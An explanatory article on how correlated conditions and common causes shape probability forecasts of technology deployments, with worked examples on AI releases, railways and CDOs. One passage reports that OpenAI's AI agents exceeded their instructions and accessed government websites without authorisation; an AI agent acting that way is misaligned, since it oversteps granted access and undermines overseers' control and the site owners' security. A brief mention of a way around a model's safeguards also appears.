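# Correlated risks in deployment forecasts: why one event can sharply change the overall probability

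## What a deployment forecast is made of

A deployment forecast is a probability that someone will release a particular technology, such as a nuclear reactor, a driverless taxi service or an AI model, or put it into use, in a specified form by a specified date. Many public forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Others come from prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Ignoring fees, a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%.

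Some forecasters predict a date instead. In *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?*, lbiii (2024) asked Metaculus users to predict the release date of a language model from the AI developer OpenAI. The combined forecast of 113 users was 12 August 2025, and the model was released on 7 August. (Users can revise their forecasts until the answer is known, so this small error is only weak evidence of what they believed in 2024.) A spread of possible dates contains a probability of release by each deadline, and that probability cannot fall as the deadline gets later. For example, on 1 September 2026 buyers on Kalshi were bidding 1 cent for a contract on the public release of Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, before October and 15 cents for one on its release before January, according to Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*.

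### What counts as deployed

A developer can give a model to a few vetted organisations, sell it to subscribers, or open it to everybody, and news reports may call any of these a release. Forecasting platforms therefore define which kinds of access count. Kalshi's rule for Mythos, which Hari quotes, requires a public release outside a closed beta (an invitation-only trial), but an expensive subscription counts. Under Polymarket's rules for OpenAI's GPT-6, as copied on the website Orrery, an open beta or a waiting list that anyone can join counts, but private access does not. A product with a name like GPT-5.5 doesn't count either, however capable it is.

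Small differences in such rules can reverse the answer. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced two versions of one model, Fable 5.1 for ordinary subscribers and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations only. Kalshi paid out on a contract about the next public release under either name, but left open its contract about a public model called Mythos. Partial access is also harder to judge than full access. The Metaculus question *Will Anthropic launch a Large Language Model* covered two levels of access before 30 September 2023. "Public" resolved as yes and "Partially Open" as ambiguous.

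Releasing a product is also different from keeping it available. Anthropic released an earlier model, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later under a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. The answer to "Will Anthropic release Fable 5 by 30 June?" is therefore yes, but the answer to "Will the public have access to Fable 5 on 30 June?" is no. Two forecasters could have given 90% and 10% for that month while disagreeing only about what the question meant.

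### Why forecasters split the question

Once the wording is settled, a forecaster can guess the probability directly or split the event into conditions that must all hold for the deployment to happen. Safety engineers have long used the second approach. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts break the path from a hazard to a harm into distinct, measurable stages and estimate the likelihood of each. The paper is about accidents and misuse, but the method also works for deployments. Each condition needs its own evidence, since an engineer may know whether a model will be ready on time but not whether a government will object to it. Splitting the event also shows which condition the total probability mostly depends on, and it lets other people dispute one estimate without rejecting the rest.

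Hari put the chance that Anthropic would ship a Mythos-class model before January 2027 at 85%, and assumed that one in four public launches would carry the Mythos name. Multiplying the two gives about 21%, which is within the market's range of 15% to 24%. This agreement is weak support for either number, because Hari could see the market prices when he chose his inputs, and neither of the two launches he counts had put the Mythos name on a public product. Splitting the forecast this way still shows that almost all of the doubt is about the name and the access that goes with it, and very little is about whether Anthropic would ship anything.

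Splitting a forecast into many steps also has a drawback, because small errors in the same direction compound when the forecaster multiplies the probabilities. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, while ten at 90% give about 35%, and few people can reliably tell a 95% chance from a 90% one.

### The terms, with numbers

Suppose a new railway line will open this year only if the manufacturer delivers the trains and the regulator certifies the track. The probability of delivery is 60%. Inspectors prefer to test the track with the new trains, though they can use borrowed ones, so certification is more likely if the trains arrive.

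| Term | Meaning | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | The probability of one condition taken alone | Certification: 70% |
| Conditional probability | The probability of one condition given that another has held or failed | Certification if the trains arrive: 90%; if they do not: 40% |
| Joint probability | The probability that all the conditions hold together | Delivery and certification: 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% |
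| Odds | The probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not | Opening: 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.17 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable an event is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is | Early ticket sales have a 60% chance if the line will open and 20% if it will not: a ratio of 3 |

The marginal probability of certification is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chances of delivery and non-delivery: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70. A forecaster updates on news by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. If the operator starts selling tickets, the odds of an opening rise from 1.17:1 to about 3.5:1, a probability of 78%.

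To get the joint probability of two conditions, the forecaster multiplies the probability of the first by the *conditional* probability of the second given the first. Each further condition adds another factor, which is its probability given that all the earlier conditions have held. Hari's calculation has this form because his "one in four" applies to launches that take place.

Two conditions are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Their conditional and marginal probabilities are then equal, so multiplying the marginals is correct. For the railway, multiplying the marginals gives 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%, which is 12 points too low because the two conditions are dependent. Correlation is one measure of dependence. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend not to account for dependence between the probabilities they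 combine.

### When all must hold, and when any is enough

The railway requires both conditions. When every condition must be met, the overall probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition, and each added condition either lowers the overall probability or leaves it unchanged.

Other forecasts have the opposite structure, in which any one of several events is enough. For example, suppose a town will get a link to the capital if either a railway or a coach service starts running, with probabilities of 60% and 70%. The probability of at least one link can't be lower than 70%, the probability of the likelier route. It equals the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability of both, because adding them counts the cases with two links twice. If the routes are independent, that is 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.42 = 88%. If the chance of getting both is 54%, perhaps because one transport budget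 pays for both, the chance of at least one falls to 76%.

The same dependence therefore raises the probability by 12 points when both events must happen and lowers it by 12 points when either is enough. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will be too pessimistic in the first case and too optimistic in the second, where the backup route tends to fail when the main one does.

Engineers draw the two structures as AND gates and OR gates in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its causes. Because the diagram tracks failure, the gates are swapped. A release that needs all five of its conditions appears as an OR gate, since it fails if any one of them is not met. Many real questions mix both structures. Kalshi's contract on the next Mythos-class model required a public release, but a model under either of two names would count.

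### An invented release with five conditions

Consider an invented AI developer that wants to release its next model to the public within a year. It will succeed only if five conditions hold:

1. The model is finished.
2. It passes the developer's own safety tests.
3. No government order blocks it.
4. There is enough computing capacity to serve it to users.
5. Management does not postpone it.

Each condition has a marginal probability of 85% and is defined without regard to whether the others hold. The second, for example, holds if the model would pass its tests once finished, whether or not the developer finishes it in time.

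Four of the five have close counterparts in recent history. In 2024 Anthropic delayed a model called Opus 3.5 without giving a new date. The Decoder reported Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the first phase of training alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The order against Fable 5 was a government action, although it came after the release.

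The fourth came from management. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first phase of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. A six-week delay would not by itself make the company miss a one-year deadline, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow.

A forecaster who treats the five conditions as independent multiplies their 85% probabilities. The result is 72% for two conditions, 61% for three, 52% for four, and 44% (0.85⁵) for all five, so the release is slightly less likely than not even though each condition is likely to hold.

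That product would be right if each 85% were the probability of a condition holding given that all the earlier ones had held. But the figures in the example are marginal probabilities, so multiplying them is right only if news about one condition wouldn't change a sensible forecaster's view of the other four, which is hard to believe.

A weakness in a model's safeguards affects two conditions in a forecast, because it makes the model less likely to pass its developer's safety tests and more likely to draw a government order. The withdrawal of Fable 5 may be an example. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's understanding of why it had to withdraw the model, which is that officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. The order gave no details, so the motive is Anthropic's inference, and the company disputed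 that so narrow a weakness justified a recall.

A single event can affect more than two conditions. The week before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont also reports that OpenAI's chief executive was calling for an industry slowdown, and that AI executives were due at the White House the day after the company announced the delay. A training pause could delay a model's completion, and a stricter view of unauthorised behaviour makes the tests harder to pass. A chief executive who favours slowing down is more likely to postpone a release, and political attention makes a government order more plausible. Beaumont does not show that the agents' misconduct caused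 all of this, but a forecaster would still have been unwise to treat the four developments as unrelated.

A common cause is an influence that acts on several conditions at once, and public alarm about AI is an obvious candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training after incidents with their agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited the pauses to a letter both companies had endorsed. Whether the incidents or the letter mattered more, something outside any single training project affected both developers at about the same time.

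Computing capacity is the part of the forecast least correlated with the others, though still somewhat correlated. A government alarmed enough to block a model may also hold up data centres or chip supplies, and investors who expect a long delay may stop paying for them.

The same event can make one condition for deployment less likely and another more likely. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed pretraining, it moved more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment (making models behave as intended), and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. A delay like this makes the developer less likely to finish on time but, if the extra work succeeds, makes the model more likely to pass its tests.

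In most of these cases, however, the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A forecaster who hears that the invented developer's model has failed its tests should also lower the chances that the government will leave it alone and that management will keep to the schedule, and should raise both if the results are good. If each condition becomes more likely once the earlier ones have held, every factor after the first is above 85%, and the joint probability is above 44%.

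## Why one event can move the total so far

How far the joint probability, or total, is above 44% depends on what the five conditions have in common. Suppose the developer works in one of two political climates. In a permissive climate, officials and the public are relaxed about AI, and each condition holds with probability 95%. In a restrictive climate, they are alarmed, and each condition holds with probability 45%. The forecaster cannot observe the climate directly and assigns an 80% probability to the permissive climate and 20% to the restrictive one.

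The example makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes all five conditions respond equally to the climate, although computing capacity would probably respond less than the others. It also assumes the conditions are independent within each climate, so a forecaster who knew the climate for certain would learn nothing about the government from the safety tests.

### The total before any news

Each condition still has a marginal probability of 85%, because 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.85. To find the total, the forecaster calculates the chance that all five conditions hold in each climate, then averages the two results.

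| | Permissive climate | Restrictive climate | Average, weighted 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition holds | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| All five hold | 0.95⁵ = 77% | 0.45⁵ = 2% | 62% |

The total is therefore 62%. Averaging each condition's probability across the climates before multiplying would give 44%, which is too low because it treats each condition as if it had its own independent climate. For example, it allows for a panic about AI that affects officials but not the developer's managers in the same country and year.

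Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The first condition has an 85% chance of holding. If it does, the probability of a permissive climate rises from 80% to 89%, so the second condition has a 90% chance. If each earlier condition holds, the third has a 92% chance, and the fourth and fifth have about 94% each. The product of the five is 62%.

This 18-point gap comes from fairly modest dependence. The correlation between any two of the conditions is about 0.3, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always hold or fail together. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probability of every condition and still disagree widely about the probability of release. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, notes that in risk models generally, an assumption about dependence does not change the marginal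 probabilities, only how probability is spread over combinations of events.

The number of events in a year can be a common cause of different kinds of loss. Jones, Stephenson and Priestley (2026) show in *Collective risk modelling of multi-peril events* that a year's total wind losses and total rain losses are positively correlated even if the wind and rain within each storm are independent, because both totals depend on the number of storms. Insurers commonly model the two separately and assume that the annual losses are independent.

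### The total after an incident

Now suppose an AI product fails and the failure becomes a national scandal. Products fail in either climate, but the press and officials are much more likely to make a scandal of a failure when they are already alarmed. The forecaster judges such a scandal to be 8 times as probable in a restrictive climate as in a permissive one.

The odds of a restrictive climate were 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The forecaster then repeats the earlier calculation with the new weights. Each condition has a probability of 0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 0.45, or 62%, and the total is 0.33 × 0.77 + 0.67 × 0.02, or 27%. (That each condition now stands at 62%, where the total stood before, is a coincidence.)

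The probability of each condition has fallen by 23 points, about a quarter of its earlier value, while the total has fallen by 35 points, more than half of its earlier value. The next table shows the result for weaker and stronger evidence. The last row is for good news, an event 8 times as probable in a permissive climate.

| Likelihood ratio for a restrictive climate | Restrictive climate | Each condition | Total |
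|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 20% | 85% | 62% |
| 2 | 33% | 78% | 52% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| 8 | 67% | 62% | 27% |
| 16 | 80% | 55% | 17% |
| 1/8 | 3% | 93% | 75% |

Good news adds 13 points, while equally strong bad news removes 35. The forecaster already thought the climate was probably permissive, so there was less room for good news to raise the estimate.

A forecaster who assumes independence will probably apply the scandal to only one condition, the one covering the risk of a government order. That condition's probability falls from 85% to 62%, the other four stay at 85%, and the total falls from 44% to 32%, a drop of 12 points instead of the correct 35. The final 32% is close to the correct 27% only because the forecaster started much too low.

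Even if the forecaster lowers each of the five conditions to 62% after the incident, multiplying them as if they were independent gives a total of 9%, which is far too low. This calculation treats each condition as if it had its own climate, and five separate climates are now unlikely to all be permissive. But the conditions share one climate, which has a one-in-three chance of being permissive, and if it is, the release will probably go ahead.

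### Where the size of the fall comes from

Part of the effect comes from multiplying the conditions' probabilities together. If all five conditions lose a tenth of their probability, the total is multiplied by 0.9 five times and falls by 41%. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, a proportional change shared by *n* conditions moves the total *n* times as far as it moves each condition. An event that affects only one condition changes the total by the same proportion as that condition.

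Securities that banks built before the 2008 financial crisis showed this even more steeply. Banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches, with the safer tranches losing money only after many borrowers had defaulted. They then pooled tranches from many such securities and divided them again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). In the worked example in Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010), if each mortgage has a 6% chance of default instead of the assumed 5%, the chance that one tranche defaults rises from 2.8% to 7.8%, and the chance that the CDO defaults rises from 0.05% to 24.7%. The tranche figures are for a pool of 100 independent mortgages, where the tranche fails once ten borrowers default. Coval, Jurek and Stafford draw the same lesson about CDOs, and conclude that most of these securities could have earned high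 ratings only if the rating agencies had been extraordinarily confident about both the default risks and the correlations.

The error in this example has a large effect because it is the same for every mortgage. If the analyst had been slightly too optimistic about some mortgages and slightly too pessimistic about others, most of the errors would have cancelled out.

The other part of the effect comes from mixing two climates whose totals are very different. The 62% chance of release is a weighted average of 77% in the permissive climate and 2% in the restrictive one. The climates differ by 50 points for a single condition and by about 76 points for all five together, so moving 10 points of probability from permissive to restrictive lowers each condition by 5 points and the total by about 7.6.

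The total changes linearly with the probabilities of the two climates, but those probabilities don't change linearly with evidence. A single event moves the forecast most when the forecaster is unsure about the common cause. The incident raises the chance of a restrictive climate from 20% to 67%, but if the forecaster had started at 1%, the same incident would have raised it only to 7%, and the total would have fallen from 77% to 72%.

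After the incident, the mixture also makes the developer more likely to miss three conditions than one. The chance that all five conditions hold is 27%, that exactly four hold is 14%, and that exactly two hold is 22%. In *Model risk on credit risk*, Molins and Vives (2015) find a similar pattern with two peaks in a model of a bank connected to many borrowers, and point out that it can make very large losses more likely than moderately large ones. They also show that their model is equivalent to one in which the economy has a good state and a bad one, as the climate does here.

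A forecast of 27% may therefore not stay near 27% for long. If later news settles which climate it is, the total will go to about 77% or about 2%.

### When any one developer is enough

Suppose three developers are trying to release such a model, and the question is whether any of them will do so within the year. Each needs its own five conditions, with the same probabilities as before. All three work in the same climate, and within either climate their results are independent.

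In a permissive climate, each of the three developers has a 77% chance of releasing, so the chance that none releases is 0.23³, or about 1%, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. In a restrictive climate, each has a 2% chance, and the chance that at least one releases is 6%. Before the incident, the permissive climate has a weight of 80% and the restrictive climate 20%, so the overall probability of at least one release is 80%. After the incident, the weights are 33% and 67%, and the overall probability falls to 37%.

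| How the forecaster treats dependence | At least one release, before the incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers share the climate | 80% | 37% |
| Each developer's total is right, but the three are independent | 95% | 61% |
| Everything is independent, and the incident affects one condition per developer | 83% | 69% |

The forecaster in the second row has the correct chance for each developer, 62% before the incident and 27% after it. The only mistake is combining them as if they were independent. Three independent attempts at 62% would make a release almost certain, but these attempts share most of their risk. The second and third developers together raise the chance of a release from 62% to 80%. They add very little protection against a restrictive climate, because all three developers would then be likely to fail.

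The last row is the more dangerous case because its starting figure is nearly right, so the forecaster has no warning of the errors behind it. Treating the conditions as independent makes each developer's probability too low (44% instead of 62%), while treating the developers as independent makes the combined probability for the three too high. These errors nearly cancel at first, but after the incident they no longer do, and the forecaster gives 69% to an outcome with a probability of 37%.

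### The general rule

The railway and coach examples follow a general pattern. If each event's own probability stays fixed, positive dependence between the events raises the chance that all of them happen and lowers the chance that at least one does.

Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, prove both halves for variables that are "associated". Some quantities never fall when one more condition holds, such as the number of conditions that hold and whether the first three all do. The conditions are associated if no two such quantities have a negative covariance, meaning that no two tend to move in opposite directions.

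Checking every pair directly is impractical, but the same paper provides a shortcut. Independent variables are always associated, and so are any variables built from them by functions that never decrease. In the release example, the climate and each condition's own luck are all independent of one another. Together, the climate and a condition's own luck determine whether it holds, and a better climate never makes a condition fail. The five conditions are therefore associated, so 44% had to be too low.

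Even if every pair of conditions is positively correlated, all of them together may be less likely to hold than if they were independent. For example, if three conditions each have a 50% probability, every pair could hold together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence, while all three hold together only 10% of the time, less than the expected 12.5%. This cannot happen when a single common cause pushes every condition in the same direction.

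Huseby and Dahl state the same rule for machines in *STK3405*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Oslo. They add that when a system combines the two structures, as the question about three developers does, nobody can tell in advance whether wrongly assuming independence will make the estimated probability too high or too low.

Dependence can also be negative. In *On Return Probabilities of Adverse Events Under Dependence* (2026), the chance of at least one failure is higher than under independence when success in one period makes failure in the next more likely. If the main link between the release conditions were the trade-off between extra safety work and finishing on time, the total would be below 44%. Even risks with a common cause may not be positively correlated at every level of severity. Jones and colleagues report that the positive correlation between annual wind and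 rain severity shrinks, and turns slightly negative over much of Europe, when they count only the more extreme weather.

### How an event reaches several conditions

The incident in the example changed the forecast by revealing something about the climate. Events can also change a forecast in other ways, and the forecaster needs to know which one applies because each calls for a different revision. Research on lending is a useful guide, since banks have long needed to know why companies go bankrupt in clusters. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) discusses three explanations: companies depend on the same economic factors, one company's default directly causes others to default, and lenders learn from one default about the risk of others.

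The collapses of Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telecommunications company, exposed accounting irregularities that other firms might have shared. Molins and Vives use the term "Enron effect" for the resulting change in the estimated default risk of companies in other industries and regions, most of which probably had no direct link to Enron. Das and colleagues describe the mechanism in the same terms as the two-climate calculation. A default changes the estimate of a hidden factor through Bayes's rule, and the default probabilities of all other firms that depend on that factor jump. An event of this kind changes what people know about the climate without changing the climate itself.

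Investors may also be unsure how likely the hidden state was in the first place. *Modeling Credit Contagion via the Updating of Fragile Beliefs* builds a model on that assumption and fits it to the price of insurance against default by European governments. This kind of contagion accounts for most of the variation in those prices.

An event can also change the conditions that several risks share. A rise in interest rates, for example, makes borrowing more expensive for all companies. For an AI release, the scandal might lead to a new law. Suppose the scandal, as well as being evidence of a restrictive climate, has a one-in-four chance of turning a permissive climate into a restrictive one. The chance of a permissive climate, which had fallen to 33%, then falls to 25%, and the total falls from 27% to 21%.

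Older evidence, such as last month's opinion polls and ministers' speeches, is still good evidence about the climate if the scandal only revealed it. If the scandal changed the climate, that evidence may describe a situation that no longer exists. A likelihood ratio captures only what the event reveals, so to allow for a new law, the forecaster must also change the probabilities inside the model.

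Finally, one failure can cause the next, as when the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 directly led to other corporate failures. A single release requires all five conditions to hold, so the first definite failure reduces the total probability to zero, and further failures cannot lower it. Such chains therefore matter mainly when the first setback is not final. For example, a model that fails its first round of safety tests may still pass a second, but repeating the tests takes months and may lead management to postpone the release.

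Chains of failures matter more when any one of several developers would be enough for deployment, because one failure can lead to the loss of the alternatives. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, compares two models of how failures spread. In the first, from Davis and Lo, every initial failure has its own chance of bringing down each survivor. If that chance is 20%, a survivor faces a 20% risk after one failure and 36% after two. In the second, from Torri and colleagues, a single infectious failure exposes every survivor that is not immune, and further failures do not add to the risk. The first model would fit developers who lose investors each time a rival fails, and the second would fit an industry-wide ban after one disaster.

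### How well the evidence separates these effects

Das and colleagues tested whether factors that lenders can observe fully explain why defaults cluster. They used data on 2,770 American companies, of which 495 defaulted between 1979 and 2004, and estimated each company's risk of default from its finances, its share price, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the period into intervals that each had the same expected number of defaults under these estimates. The actual number of defaults varied more between intervals than it would have by chance if the observable factors fully explained the clustering.

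Das and colleagues needed an extra correlation of only 1% to 4% to account for the excess, compared with other researchers' estimates of about 14% to 20% for the overall correlation. They also accept that a missing economic variable could explain part of the result. But even a small correlation can matter a great deal for extreme outcomes. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) found strong evidence of hidden common factors in data on American companies from the same years. On their test portfolios, conventional methods that ignored those factors underestimated extreme losses by a factor of about ten.

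Researchers disagree about whether observable factors fully explain why defaults cluster. Molins and Vives cite 2010 work by Lando which argued that they do. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Azizpour and colleagues, who found that even observable and hidden factors together could not explain all the clustering. They took this as strong evidence that defaults cause one another.

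Mori tried to separate the explanations using only the number of defaults each year from 1920 to 2023. A model with a fluctuating economy and no contagion fitted better than either contagion model alone. Adding Davis and Lo's gradual contagion to the fluctuating economy then improved the fit substantially for all companies combined and for the riskier ones. Adding all-at-once contagion helped little, because the fluctuating economy could already produce most of that pattern. The evidence was much weaker for the safest companies.

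Someone forecasting AI releases or nuclear plants has far less data than 104 years of annual counts, so they can rarely use statistics to tell which effect is present. The forecaster has to judge by looking at who has acted differently since the event and whether those actors would have done so anyway.

### Events that should move the total little

In *Ripples in a pond*, Slovic (1987) compares industrial accidents to pebbles dropped in water. Some accidents affect only the victims and the company responsible, while others also affect other companies, government agencies and whole industries. Heavy news coverage does not show which kind an event is, and many prominent events should hardly change a deployment forecast.

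An event that the forecaster already expected can move the total only a little, because today's forecast must equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the scandal had a 40% chance of happening in a restrictive climate and 5% in a permissive one, which makes 12% overall. The total falls to 27% if the scandal happens and rises to 67% if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 62%. Now suppose the forecaster thought an event 90% likely, and the event affects the total only as evidence about the climate. The opposite outcome has a 10% chance and could raise the total to at most 77%, the forecast if the climate were certain to be permissive. The expected event therefore cannot bring the total below about 61%. A scheduled vote that goes as everyone predicted is an example, however much attention it gets.

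An event may also be specific to one firm. If one of the three developers drops out because its founders quarrel, the chance of at least one release falls only from 80% to 77%. If it drops out because of a scandal with the usual likelihood ratio of 8, the chance falls to 34%. Both events remove one developer, but the scandal also lowers the chances of the other two. These cases can be hard to tell apart at first. Enron's problems seemed specific to one company until lenders asked whether other companies kept their accounts the same way. A useful test is whether the cause of the failure could be present at other firms.

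An event also has less effect when the conditions it bears on are nearly settled. Suppose that three of the five conditions have held by the time the scandal breaks. This is evidence of a permissive climate, which now has a probability of 97%, and the total has risen to 88%. The scandal lowers the total by 10 points, to 78%, whereas at the start of the year it would have lowered it by 35 points. This assumes that the scandal only provides evidence about the climate. A new law could reopen a condition that had seemed settled, for example by requiring the developer to repeat its safety tests.

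## Asking for conditional probabilities

The simplest way to handle dependence is to put the conditions in order, ask how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have held, and multiply the answers. A forecaster who uses this method, called the chain rule, doesn't need a theory of the political climate or an estimate of correlation, because the conditional probabilities already account for the dependence.

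### The five questions

For the invented release, the questions and the correct answers are:

| Question | Chance of a permissive climate at this point | Answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the developer finish the model? | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| If so, will the model pass its safety tests? | 89% | 90% | 76% |
| If it passes, will the government leave it alone? | 95% | 92% | 70% |
| If no order blocks it, will there be enough computing capacity? | 97% | 94% | 66% |
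| If all four have held, will management keep to the schedule? | 99% | 94% | 62% |

The forecaster doesn't need to write down the second column, but it shows why the answers rise. A condition is about 2.1 times as likely to hold in a permissive climate as in a restrictive one (0.95 ÷ 0.45). Each condition that holds therefore multiplies the odds of a permissive climate by about 2.1, and the odds rise from 4 to 1 at the start to about 79 to 1 before the last question. The answers approach but can't exceed 95%, the probability that a condition holds when the climate is certain to be permissive.

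Most of the rise in the total comes from the first few answers. A forecaster who gets the second answer right and then repeats it for the other three conditions reaches about 55%, and one who stops adjusting after the third answer reaches 60%. This shortcut is useful because questions with four assumptions are hard to think about. It works here because all five conditions share one cause. If the government and the managers also shared another worry, such as an election, the forecaster would need to think through each later question on its own.

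A failure is more informative than a success in this example, because a condition is 11 times as likely to fail in a restrictive climate as in a permissive one. If the developer doesn't finish the model, the chance of a restrictive climate rises from 20% to 73%, and the chance that the model would have passed its tests falls from 85% to 58%. The 58% doesn't affect the overall probability of release, because an unfinished model can't be released, but the forecaster can still use it as a check. The overall probability of passing must equal the weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so a forecaster who gives 85% overall and 90% after a success must also give roughly 58% after a failure. If that looks far too low, either the 85% or the 90% is wrong.

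### Choosing the order

Asking about the two events in either order gives the same product if the answers are consistent. For the railway line, starting with delivery gives 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%, and starting with certification gives 0.70 × 0.77, which is also 54%. But the 77% is the chance that the trains arrived given that inspectors certified the track, which most people would find harder to judge than the 90%. People also tend to confuse the two conditional probabilities. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) lists this "confusion of the inverse" among the known biases in judging dependence.

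The best order for the questions is usually the order in which the conditions will be settled, with causes before effects. The forecaster can then cross off each condition once it is met and multiply the remaining answers to get the current forecast. If two conditions will be settled at about the same time, the one with better historical data should go first, because past frequencies are usually marginal probabilities. If the answers for a pair look doubtful, the forecaster can answer in both orders and compare the products.

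### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks forecasters should not multiply the probabilities of stages at all. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the reference website Arbital, quotes him calling this "a doomed methodology". Its main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

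By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. It objects to the 25%, which was supposed to be Trump's chance given that he had already passed the first four stages.

The chain rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the numbers or the list of stages. A forecaster may use marginal probabilities where the rule needs conditional ones. Even one who knows the rule may update too little, because imagined success is less persuasive than success that has happened. In the running example, a forecaster who raises the later answers by only half as much as they should gets a total of 53% instead of 62%. If the first three conditions then hold, the forecaster's figures imply an 80% chance for the rest,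 when the correct figure is 88%.

Another fault is listing a stage that success does not require. Silver's last stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand. When the outcome can happen without a stage, the product gives the probability of only one route to it.

People also avoid extreme probabilities, so splitting an event into more stages lowers their final estimate. If an event with a 60% chance is split into six stages, the stages must average about 92% each. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80%, and gives every stage that probability, will get 26%. Arbital adds that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this error, because they distrust probabilities like 90%, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. In the running example, three of the correct probabilities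 are above 90%, and a forecaster who refuses to go that high cannot reach 62%.

These are good reasons for care, but the Trump case is weak evidence for abandoning the method. It is one election, and critics chose it because the forecast had failed. The market price in March also reflected polls and winning margins, not just that Trump had passed four stages. Even if the right figure for the last two stages together was 75%, combining it with Silver's 50% for each of the first four gives 4.7%, which is three times his forecast but still low.

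### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method on a larger scale in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour. The contest judges' own probabilities of such AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a probability for each of ten steps, conditional on the steps before it, and the last column below follows from their figures.

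| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Chance of the outcome once this step and all earlier ones have held |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.7% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 10% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 17% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 38% |
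| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 54% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 60% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 86% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 100% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps lower it most, since their probabilities multiply to about 1%, while the probabilities of avoiding the five possible derailments multiply to 38%. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 79% would give a total of 10%, and a mean of 92% would give 45%, so moderate disagreement about each step can change the final probability by a factor of 25 or 100.

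Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew the objection, conceding that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They name two errors to look for: ignoring parallel routes and failing to condition fully. They declare themselves "innocent of both sins" and say, as evidence, that their figures for chip production and for cheap, efficient chips would have been substantially lower if they had not assumed that earlier steps had succeeded. In their forecast, success at some steps also makes others less likely. For example, they expect progress towards AGI to increase the chance of regulation and war, because people would fear for their jobs and rival states for their power. Sanders had also won prizes in several forecasting competitions, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation for the low result.

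Critics have objected that many of the steps are not strict requirements. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can work with clumsier robots, so a shortfall in one area may not prevent success if another does better than expected. Using conditional probabilities does not fix this problem. Suppose a charity needs £10,000 from two donors, each of whom is equally likely to give any amount up to £10,000, independently of the other. The chance that they give enough in total is 50%. A forecaster who requires £5,000 from each gets 25%, even though every conditional probability in the calculation is correct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply to the general objection that they chose generic steps which do not assume any particular algorithm or requirement. Generic steps help to allow for alternative designs, but they help less when a surplus in one step makes up for a shortfall in another.

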